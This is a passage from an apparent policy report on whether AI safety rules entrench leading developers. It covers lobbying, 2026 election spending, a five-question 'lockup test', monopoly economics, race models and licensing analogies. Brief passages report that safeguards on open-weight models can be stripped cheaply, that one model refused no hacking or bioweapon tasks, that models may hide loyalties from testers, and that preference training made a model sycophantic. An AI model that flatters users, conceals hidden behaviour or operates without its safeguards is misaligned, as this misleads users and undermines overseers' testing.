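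The category for evading the law includes alleged breaches of copyright and privacy rules. A company that ignores a copyright law may do great harm, but it has not shaped the law. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a regulation. Their count is more useful as a record of arguments, the most common of which were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15). These are arguments for fewer rules, and a company that wanted a barrier against newcomers would be unlikely to rely on them.

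Most lobbying over the European Union's AI Act also aimed for weaker rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, in which 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Another said that companies had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold so that it covered fewer models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied on behalf of the French startup Mistral for a provision that would have exempted the company.

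These attempts fit the idea of capture better than entrenchment. A higher threshold exempts the companies just below it, which are often the leaders' nearest challengers, and Mistral was a challenger to much larger American companies. The same caution applies to the Act's code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Industry took part in the drafting, and Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts weakened the code until its human rights protections became optional. If the critics are right, the public lost some protection, but the change relieved newcomers of the same duties as the leaders.

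### Money in the 2026 elections

In early 2024, only four of Wei and colleagues' experts named donations as an important channel. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and a few executives and investors have since given more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which can legally spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

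*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026), and Dario Amodei gave a further $1 million (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

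The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending against Bores at more than $8.1 million and Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted slightly less, with $21.3 million going to this contest out of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so if Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, it probably failed.

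Leading the Future had little more success in November. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and the candidate it backed most heavily in a competitive race lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry gives modest sums to candidates who would win anyway, to reward loyalty and improve its record of backing winners. The Campaign Legal Center thinks AI donors are following crypto's example. Such donations do not change who is elected, but they may earn the gratitude of someone who will be in Congress for years.

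Voters would not necessarily have learned from the advertisements what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's MAGA movement and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

Most of the industry's money therefore opposed strict rules, and a smaller part supported them. This counts against a simple version of Stigler's theory, in which leading companies see safety rules as a barrier to entry and pay to get them. OpenAI's leaders appear to have moved away from seeking such rules. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, reports that Altman's proposal for licences had disappeared from the company's public advocacy by early 2025. But Brockman gives in a personal capacity, and Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*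 (2026) also names the AI startup Perplexity among Leading the Future's donors. Because the network's donors have different interests, we can't infer from its spending what the leading companies as a group expect from regulation.

A leading company's opposition to a rule doesn't prove that the rule is harmless to newcomers either. Suppose a rule costs the company $50 million a year but keeps out a rival that would have taken $30 million of its annual profit. The company will lobby against the rule because it is $20 million worse off, even though the rule protects it from a challenger. A company can also support a rule for more than one reason. Anthropic may believe that safeguards are necessary, expect to meet them more cheaply than OpenAI would, or both. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies sometimes back regulation because a rival is doing something unpopular.

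In election law terms, the 2026 contest looks more like one party fighting another than like two parties dividing the seats. A provision that both networks wanted would deserve more suspicion, because no group with comparable money would be left to speak for smaller companies. Rivals can still cooperate, as California's parties did in 2001 when, after years of fighting each other, they agreed on a district map that protected nearly all incumbents.

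### Where the comparison fails

Legislators and officials have their own reasons for regulating AI, which may have nothing to do with helping the leading AI companies. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, written about SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, imagines an agency set up to prevent AI catastrophes. Few catastrophes occur, but parents start homeschooling their children with AI. Teachers' unions complain to the legislators who control the agency's budget, and the agency begins to find fault with the safety paperwork for the models those parents use. The incumbents protected by the rule in this story are schools, and the AI companies are the challengers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies to the groups with reason to resist AI.

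The government may also want control for itself. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that American officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its programmes, told OpenAI to delay a release, and imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for a time. A governing party does not normally face such treatment under its own election law. The public can also resist. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.

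These checks work least well for companies that do not exist yet. A legislator loses no votes when a rule discourages someone from founding a company, because nobody misses a product that never appeared. The people who blocked data centres, by contrast, knew what would be built near their homes. Legislators have less reason to entrench AI leaders than to entrench themselves, but little reason to notice if they entrench AI leaders by accident.

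A more serious difference is that elections and safety law have different purposes. Elections exist so that voters can replace the people in power, so a rule that prevents replacement defeats their purpose. Safety law is meant to prevent harm, the goal named in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews. It would be absurd to condemn a safety rule merely because it kept a reckless company from releasing a dangerous model. Some people argue that fewer competitors would be safer, because companies racing each other cut corners. Even if they are wrong, a legislature may reasonably accept some loss of competition in return for enough safety.

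The analogy therefore supports a weaker conclusion for AI than for elections. There is good reason to presume a conflict of interest when politicians write rules for their own re-election, but an AI company's influence on a safety rule is only a reason to look closely at what the rule does.

### The lockup test

That examination can follow five questions, which together form the lockup test. The test is this report's own reconstruction from election law, not an established legal doctrine.

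1. Who shaped the rule?
2. Does its burden fall more heavily on challengers than on leaders?
3. Does that burden track danger?
4. Would a less exclusionary rule protect the public as well?
5. Can outsiders get the rule revised?

The question of who shaped the rule comes from Issacharoff's proposal to judge a district map by who drew it. His version is too strict for AI, because leading companies will have advised on almost any competent rule. Delaware's closer examination of takeover defences is a better model, since it doesn't presume the directors were wrong. One can compare a bill's drafts with what companies asked for, but the record will have gaps. Bot Mutiny's summary says that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog considers this a breach of disclosure rules, which the evenly divided Federal Election Commission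 enforces. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* complains of secrecy among supporters of regulation too.

The second question matters because a rule can set the same requirement for everyone and still exclude newcomers. If every party needs 50,000 signatures to get on the ballot, a party with 500,000 members needs only one member in ten to sign, while a party with 5,000 members needs signatures from at least 45,000 non-members. AI rules should likewise be judged by comparing each company's extra cost with its resources. The extra cost matters more than the total because a leader whose existing practice has become the legal standard may have nothing new to pay for.

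Because the test includes whether a rule's burden tracks danger, it does not count every exclusion as a fault. Issacharoff criticized the Supreme Court for accepting Minnesota's justification of its rule on small parties without testing it, and an AI rule needs a stricter check. If legislators justify the rule by the risk of biological weapons, its burden should fall most heavily on models that could help someone make one, whoever developed them. A newcomer with such a model has no claim to an exemption. Election law is of limited help here because it rarely deals with challengers who are themselves dangerous. One exception was Colorado's attempt to keep Trump off the ballot, in which the two sides disagreed about who posed the danger.

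Leading companies hold much of the information about how dangerous a model is, so a regulator who relies on them to answer the third question lets them influence the rule again. Independent researchers and challengers need enough access to dispute the companies' answer.

Hasen and Cain object that nobody knows how much competition is enough. The fourth question partly avoids this objection because it compares two rules, which doesn't require knowing the ideal number of companies. For example, Congress could have limited sulphur emissions and let power stations choose how to meet the limit. We can see, without knowing how many coal mines there should be, that this would have excluded fewer of them. Schleicher reasoned similarly when he accepted laws that favour two parties on condition that challengers can enter the primaries. But the alternative rule has to protect the public as well as the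 original does. If it is more open but somewhat less safe, the test can't determine which rule to choose, so legislators have to choose and defend their choice.

The last question from Ely's theory is whether the people a rule harms can get it changed. Tennessee's districts may have been fair in 1901, and they became a lockup only because the voters who later lost by them could not force a change. An AI rule can go out of date much faster, as training methods improve and costs fall. Someone outside the leading companies and the regulator should therefore be able to force a review and have the information to argue the case. Leicht reports that the American government plans to classify its designations of frontier models. A company could hardly challenge a designation without seeing the reasons for it.

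No single answer is enough to show that a rule is bad. If a leading company influenced the rule, or if the rule burdens challengers more, that is a reason to ask for a justification. The questions about danger and alternatives test whether there is one. A rule that fails those tests does less damage if it is easy to revise than if it will stand for decades.

The exemption that Mistral sought from the EU's AI Act is a useful case for the test because a challenger shaped it. It would have lightened the burden on a newcomer, so it was not a lockup. But it would have failed the third question if Mistral's models were as dangerous as those the Act still covered. Legislators could then have refused the exemption on safety grounds and offered Mistral help with compliance costs instead.

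## Would the leaders stay ahead without rules, and is more competition safer?

A safety rule can entrench AI leaders only if somebody could otherwise overtake them. Compliance costs change little if the price of chips already keeps every newcomer out, but a rule that delays a newcomer by a year may decide who wins if that newcomer is only four months behind. Legal scholars disagree about how easily newcomers could overtake the leaders, and the central question is whether AI is a natural monopoly, a concept that Schleicher applied to two-party politics.

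### The case that AI tends towards monopoly

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and applications. Each layer depends on the ones below it, and the lowest are highly concentrated. By the estimates they cite, Nvidia supplies 80% to 95% of AI processors. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines for making the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud, where developers rent computing power.

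Training a model costs a great deal up front, while each answer costs very little, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost more thinly than a small rival can. Narechania and Sitaraman add that data may favour the first companies to enter a market, because users' questions help improve the model, and a better model attracts more users, who ask more questions. They conclude that only one or a few underlying models are likely to emerge in many fields.

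They don't expect open source to change this. Developers of open models still need chips and cloud services from the same large companies, which can favour their own products. In 2019, for example, Amazon launched a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB, and so profited from other people's work. A large company may also give software away to strengthen its own position, as Google did with Android.

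### The reply from falling costs

Narechania and Sitaraman wrote before DeepSeek's cheap models appeared. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review's online companion, argue that events since then have made the case for monopoly out of date. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost, C(Q₁ + Q₂), than two firms that share it, C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Whether a high initial cost leads to this depends partly on the size of the market. Goldstein and Salib compare a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5 and about $5 billion for answering users with the $13 billion or more in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025. They see room for several companies in such a market. But they also note that frontier companies lose a lot of money, mostly because they invest heavily in research and growth. A newcomer at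 the frontier would have to fund similar losses, so entry is harder than the comparison suggests.

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is about fast followers, companies that match the leaders' models a few months later. OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4. In late 2024, DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib also cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of training halves every eight months. They say railways would not have been much of a natural monopoly if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast.

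If costs halve every eight months, they fall by only about 40% in six months, which isn't enough to make a six-month-old frontier model cheap. The rest of their explanation is that a model's performance rises very slowly with compute. If doubling performance takes a thousand times as much compute, a model 90% as good as the leader's needs about 35% of the compute. If the leader spent $1 billion, a follower could train such a model after six months of falling costs for about $210 million, which is still far more than most startups can raise.

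Goldstein and Salib also doubt that users' data gives the leaders much protection. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends on designing good problems, which doesn't require millions of customers. OpenAI even found in 2025 that training on users' preferences had made one of its models excessively flattering.

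*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, identifies a technical area in which closed developers might pull clearly ahead, possibly by applying reinforcement learning directly to users' feedback. If so, having customers would again be an advantage, even though Goldstein and Salib expected reinforcement learning to make customer data unimportant.

The two pairs of scholars also answer somewhat different questions. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, and agree that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models. They could be right about models while Narechania and Sitaraman are right about the chip and cloud companies that every developer depends on.

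### How far behind the challengers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dated each open-weight model's score to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap at release has varied without an obvious trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026.

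Other measures put the challengers further back. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private results deserve more weight. Raschka notes that the leaders may also have stronger unreleased models.

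For safety law, the gap in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, lists GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at hacking tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A rule that delays challengers by half a year could therefore double their disadvantage. The same figures also suggest that anyone may be able to use a downloaded model to do whatever a leader's model could do to a computer network about half a year earlier.

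A follower that stays four months behind limits what the leaders can charge but doesn't displace them. Mozilla, which favours open models, reported in September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader and cost 60% as much. According to Interconnects, closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up.

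The lead in AI has changed hands. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as having a plausible claim to the best model at some time in the past two or three years. They add that Google looked like the obvious monopolist in 2017, when it had just invented the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison, and Anthropic's models had also been the first closed models to reach Kimi's and Ergo's scores.

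But all four companies already existed in 2023, so these changes of lead don't show that a newcomer could win. The leaders can probably be displaced, mostly by each other and by well-funded followers. Rules can therefore still entrench them, and the most damaging rules would be those that slow the followers or stop the release of open weights.

### Removing the cheapest challengers for security reasons

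The best open-weight models are Chinese, so restricting them for security reasons can also remove the leaders' cheapest competition. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported on how American companies use these models. They began the inquiry in April and examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

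A 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China compares Chinese models to Huawei network equipment. Small American phone companies bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model may be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

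The chairs' case also rests on what the models can do. An American frontier developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also called Zhipu, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer presumably competes with Z.ai, but the federal standards institute NIST also called Z.ai's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. An older Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

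But companies had reasons to choose the Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Chinese models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 families of them. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The chairs themselves found no American model with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), their inquiry asked whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

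A complete ban would force that choice on them. By Raschka's measure, companies limited to American open-weight models would go from three months behind the frontier to six. Their best option would come from Amazon, one of the three companies that dominate the cloud. The ban would hurt startups more, because large companies could pay for a closed model instead. Some of the money companies now save would go to the leaders.

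The House chairs recommend narrower measures, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026). They would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American open models. The restriction addresses one danger they describe, that a model may contain flaws or loyalties that ordinary tests miss. It wouldn't stop criminals from using the models, even if it were extended to food delivery apps, because criminals can download them regardless of the rules for companies.

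The case for a country-of-origin rule depends largely on how well testing works. If independent laboratories can find hidden behaviour, admitting any model that passes their tests would protect the public and exclude fewer competitors. If they can't, origin is a crude but reasonable substitute for testing wherever a failure would be serious. According to IANS, the committees think running the models on American servers already reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. That risk alone therefore wouldn't justify a wider ban.

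The chairs also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Stopping the fraud would protect an advantage the leaders earned, which isn't entrenchment. But it could also slow fast followers and raise their costs. Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely because of how training works, but that forecast is less certain if the followers have relied on copying.

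### Does a race make AI more dangerous?

Newcomers might make AI cheaper but less safe, because companies that fear losing may skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically. Altman also told the Senate in 2023 that a regulator would find a small number of companies easier to watch.

In the model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

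Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival raises its expected payoff by se. The cut also makes disaster more likely in cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. If teams are already taking risks, doubling their number therefore halves their safety.

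When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, because a strong team expects to win anyway. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. Staying behind gives it s(1 − e), where e is the share of the payoff it loses when a rival wins. Overtaking is better for the runner-up only when s is above Δ/e, so a leader with a bigger lead can be safer without being overtaken.

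The disaster risks below are calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with e set to 0.5. When µ is 0.5, dropping all precautions helps a team more than any difference in skill, but when µ is 6, skill matters much more.

| What teams know | µ = 0.5, two teams | µ = 0.5, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
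| Only their own | 78% | 86% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. When every team's capability is public, extra teams increase the danger because they make a close runner-up more likely.

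AI companies publish test scores and outsiders rank them, so today's industry is probably closest to the public-information case, except for whatever the companies keep unreleased. That favours the argument for fewer competitors. But when skill matters little, going from five teams to two still leaves a risk of 67%, because even two companies can race each other recklessly.

The model's assumptions limit its usefulness to a legislator. It assumes that once one team wins, nothing the losers do matters. If followers can earn good money by finishing three months late, they have less reason to gamble on being first. The model also includes no customers, courts or insurers to punish a careless team, and no small accidents to learn from. Armstrong and colleagues further assume that precautions always slow a team down, but a company may win business customers because its AI is more reliable.

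Relaxing these assumptions doesn't always strengthen the case for competition. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality any developer with a dangerous enough AI system can. If each developer independently had a 2% chance of causing one in a given year, the total risk would be about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten. Z.ai's models suggest that followers may copy the leaders' abilities without their safeguards.

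Still, the number of teams is only one thing a government could change. Besides mergers, Armstrong and colleagues suggest greater trust and agreements that let teams step back from the race. A law could also set a minimum level of safety for everyone. If no team may go below s = 0.9, none can win by doing so, whether there are two teams or five. This works only if the authorities can tell how safe each team is, which is the best argument for having few companies to supervise. A country could keep inspectors at each of three frontier developers, but it might not have enough for thirty.

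### What a closed market costs

Concentration makes supervision easier at first but removes other sources of scrutiny. A rival has the skill to find faults in a leader's model and a reason to publish them. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that companies in a concentrated industry often depend on each other for chips, cloud services or models, so they may avoid lawsuits that would upset a supplier. Concentration also carries the risk of shared security flaws that Kapoor and Narayanan warn about, and one company's failure does more harm when more hospitals and banks rely on it.

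The remaining companies also gain power unrelated to safety. Narechania and Sitaraman expect a few AI companies to gain political influence from their wealth and from shaping what people read. They warn that waiting to regulate gives these companies time to consolidate their position. Goldstein and Salib are less worried. They think some market power may be useful because the prospect of high profits encourages companies to invest in better models, but they count on fast followers to take those profits away within months. If safety law removed those followers, Goldstein and Salib's defence of a concentrated frontier would lose its main support.

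A regulator can become dependent too. If there are only two frontier developers, it can check one company's account of a danger only against the other's, and both may prefer the same answer. Its penalties also become harder to use. DoorDash estimated that replacing a single model inside a larger system could take six months. If half the country's hospitals relied on one developer, an agency that found its model unsafe would have to choose between leaving it in use and interrupting the hospitals' work. An agency overseeing ten developers would have more inspections to carry out, but shutting one down would probably disrupt fewer users.

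## Would licensing protect the companies that already hold licences?

Most safety rules let a company sell its product while it complies. Licensing stops it from selling a product until an official approves it, so a slow or cautious official protects every company already in the market, even if nobody intends it. An established company earns money from its approved products while it waits, but a newcomer has only its investors' money. A startup that spends $30 million a month and has one model to sell would spend $180 million during a six-month review, before its first sale.

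Waiting for approval puts a newcomer further behind only if it waits longer than the leader. If every model waits three months, a newcomer that was three months behind the leader stays three months behind. But if the leader gets its approval in one month and the newcomer in four, the gap doubles to six months.

### Licensing a company, a training run or a release

A licence can cover a company, a single training run or the release of a finished model. The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 would have licensed companies. According to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, developers of models such as GPT-4 would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To hold a licence, they would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. These requirements would be much easier for a company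 that releases ten models a year to meet than for one trying to release its first, because the larger company can spread the cost over all its models.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licence that covers a model from training through release, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Developers would need permission before training a model above a large compute threshold. To apply, they would give the regulator a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will develop, and proof of agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. Starting before training helps guard against the risks of theft and internal use before release, but it also favours current leaders, because they can base their forecasts on earlier models that newcomers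 don't have.

A licence for release leaves developers free to train what they like, but they must spend the money before they know whether they can release the model. Investors therefore face the risk that the regulator will refuse the licence as well as the risk that the model will fail. A bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 comes close to this type of licensing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that developers of advanced models would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme before their models entered interstate or foreign commerce. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the requirement would cover open-source releases, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

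### Airlines and hospitals

The United States licensed airlines for forty years. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 required interstate airlines to hold a certificate, and airlines that were already flying got theirs automatically. Sixteen of these were "trunk" airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes. By 1978 air traffic had grown enormously, but the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had admitted no new trunk airlines, and mergers had reduced the original sixteen to ten. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy counted 79 applications between 1950 and 1974 from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, none of which the CAB granted.

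The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) had great discretion. An applicant had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service, and the CAB could consider whether a new airline would take passengers from an existing one. Existing airlines could argue against the application at a hearing. The CAB was also slow. World Airways applied in 1967 to offer cheap flights between New York and Los Angeles, and more than six years later the CAB dismissed the application because the evidence was out of date. Even Continental, an established airline, waited eight years for permission to fly between Denver and San Diego, and got it only because a court intervened.

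This made flying more expensive, as fares within California showed. The CAB had no authority over an airline that never left the state, and in the mid-1970s Pacific Southwest Airlines charged about $19 to fly the 338 miles between Los Angeles and San Francisco. A ticket for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington, a route the CAB did regulate, cost about $42. The large airlines attributed the difference to California's good weather and heavy traffic, which probably explains some of it.

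These refusals had little to do with safety, which the FAA had handled separately since its creation in 1958. In 1978 Congress began to phase out the CAB's control over entry but kept the FAA's safety certificates. Newcomers such as Midway and People Express soon started flying. Many later failed, but accident rates kept falling. So a safety licence can coexist with an open market. An AI regulator should never have to judge whether the country needs another model, which is the kind of test the CAB used to close the airline market.

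Safety certificates can also favour established companies when the rules exempt existing products. Boeing certified its 737 MAX as a change to a design that the FAA first approved in 1967, so the aircraft did not have to meet every newer standard. A manufacturer with an entirely new design would have to meet them all. *Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024. But that count leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two MAX crashes, and a collision over Washington in January 2025 killed another 67. An AI law could repeat the mistake if it approved a leader's new model as an update to an old one. Only testing can show whether Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is a small or a large change from Fable 5.

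In many states, new hospitals also have to prove that they are needed, and existing hospitals can formally oppose their applications. New York began requiring this "certificate of need" in 1964, and most states followed, hoping to save money by preventing empty beds and duplicated equipment. Stratmann and Koopman (2016), in *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care*, found that states with these laws had 30% fewer hospitals per resident. However, states that kept the laws may have differed in other ways, and the study's publisher, the Mercatus Center, favours free markets.

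Restricting entry might still make patients safer, because surgeons improve with practice. Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) studied older Americans who had heart bypass surgery. In states that had certificate-of-need rules throughout the study period, the average hospital performed 191 such operations a year, and 4.4% of the patients died. In states without the rules, the average hospital performed 104, and 5.1% died. A later study by other researchers found no such difference. When Pennsylvania dropped its rules in 1996, more hospitals began offering heart surgery. Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010), in *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, found that patients then moved towards the better surgeons, but the cost of the new units roughly cancelled out the benefit. Opening the market did less good there than in aviation, and the hospital evidence gives some support to the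 view that a few experienced AI developers would be safer than many new ones.

### Drugs

Drug approval is a closer match for AI licensing because it concerns the danger of a product. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking only its taste, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* tells this story as a warning about AI, whose developers also decide for themselves which tests to run. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety, but a company could start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

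The number of new drugs then fell by more than half. Some of that decline might have happened anyway, if chemists had already made the easiest discoveries. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, tested this by comparing American companies with British ones, which could draw on the same science but were less heavily regulated. Research productivity collapsed at the smaller American companies but declined only moderately at the largest. The largest also sold more because they had fewer competitors, and this more than made up for their losses, so a rule that applied equally to every company left the largest better off.

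Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed that a regulator can favour older and larger companies without being under their influence. The FDA may therefore favour large drug companies even if they have not captured it. Officials can hardly take back an approval once people have been harmed, so they keep asking for evidence until they feel confident. They need less evidence from a company they know well, and they know the older and larger companies best.

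A simplified example shows how much this could matter for AI. An agency approves a model once the odds that it is dangerous fall to 1 to 100, and each month of testing that finds no problem halves the odds. The agency starts with odds of 4 to 100 for a leader with a good record and 16 to 100 for an unknown newcomer. The leader gets approval after two months and the newcomer after four. The agency applies the same rule to both, and it may even be right about the odds. Banning officials from taking industry jobs would not shorten the newcomer's wait, but adding testers would if they could do two months of testing in one.

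Officials also have personal reasons to wait, because they are more likely to be praised for blocking a harmful product than for approving a useful one quickly. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who held up thalidomide in the United States, received a medal from President Kennedy. In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. AIDS patients pushed the FDA the other way in the late 1980s, protesting outside the agency until it sped up access to experimental treatments. They could do so because they knew which drugs they were waiting for, unlike the people who might benefit from a startup's unreleased AI model.

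Approval rules can also be designed to help companies that follow the leaders. Until 1984, the maker of a copied drug often had to repeat much of the original company's research. Congress then let generic makers rely on that research if they could show that their copy was equivalent, and generic drugs went from about 19% of American prescriptions to about 90%. The same idea could help companies close behind the leaders in AI, although equivalence is harder to show for models than for pills containing the same molecule, because two models with the same test scores may behave quite differently.

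### When approval helps an unknown company

An approval can also make up for a company's lack of reputation. Moderna had never brought a product to market when the FDA authorised its Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, a week after Pfizer's. Tens of millions of Americans took it, which they would hardly have done on the word of an unfamiliar company. (Moderna also had billions of dollars from the government, so approval was not its only help.)

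Studies of licensed workers provide more systematic evidence. Law and Marks (2009), in *Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws on Minorities*, used American census records from 1870 to 1960 to test whether licensing laws kept Black workers out of skilled jobs. The laws seldom did, and they often helped Black workers in jobs where customers found quality hard to judge. A licence gave customers a reason to trust someone they might otherwise have turned away out of prejudice. But customers with better information may ignore licences. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a website where people hire tradespeople and found that customers paid attention to reviews and prices but very little to licences.

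AI probably resembles the first case. A hospital can't easily tell whether a new company's model is safe, so it tends to buy from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Credible official approval would give the new company a chance, but a voluntary certificate could do the same without banning companies that lack one. Compulsory approval needs a different justification, which is that a model can hurt people who never chose to buy it. For example, a voluntary certificate would not stop a terrorist from using an uncertified model to make a biological weapon.

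### The MONITOR Act

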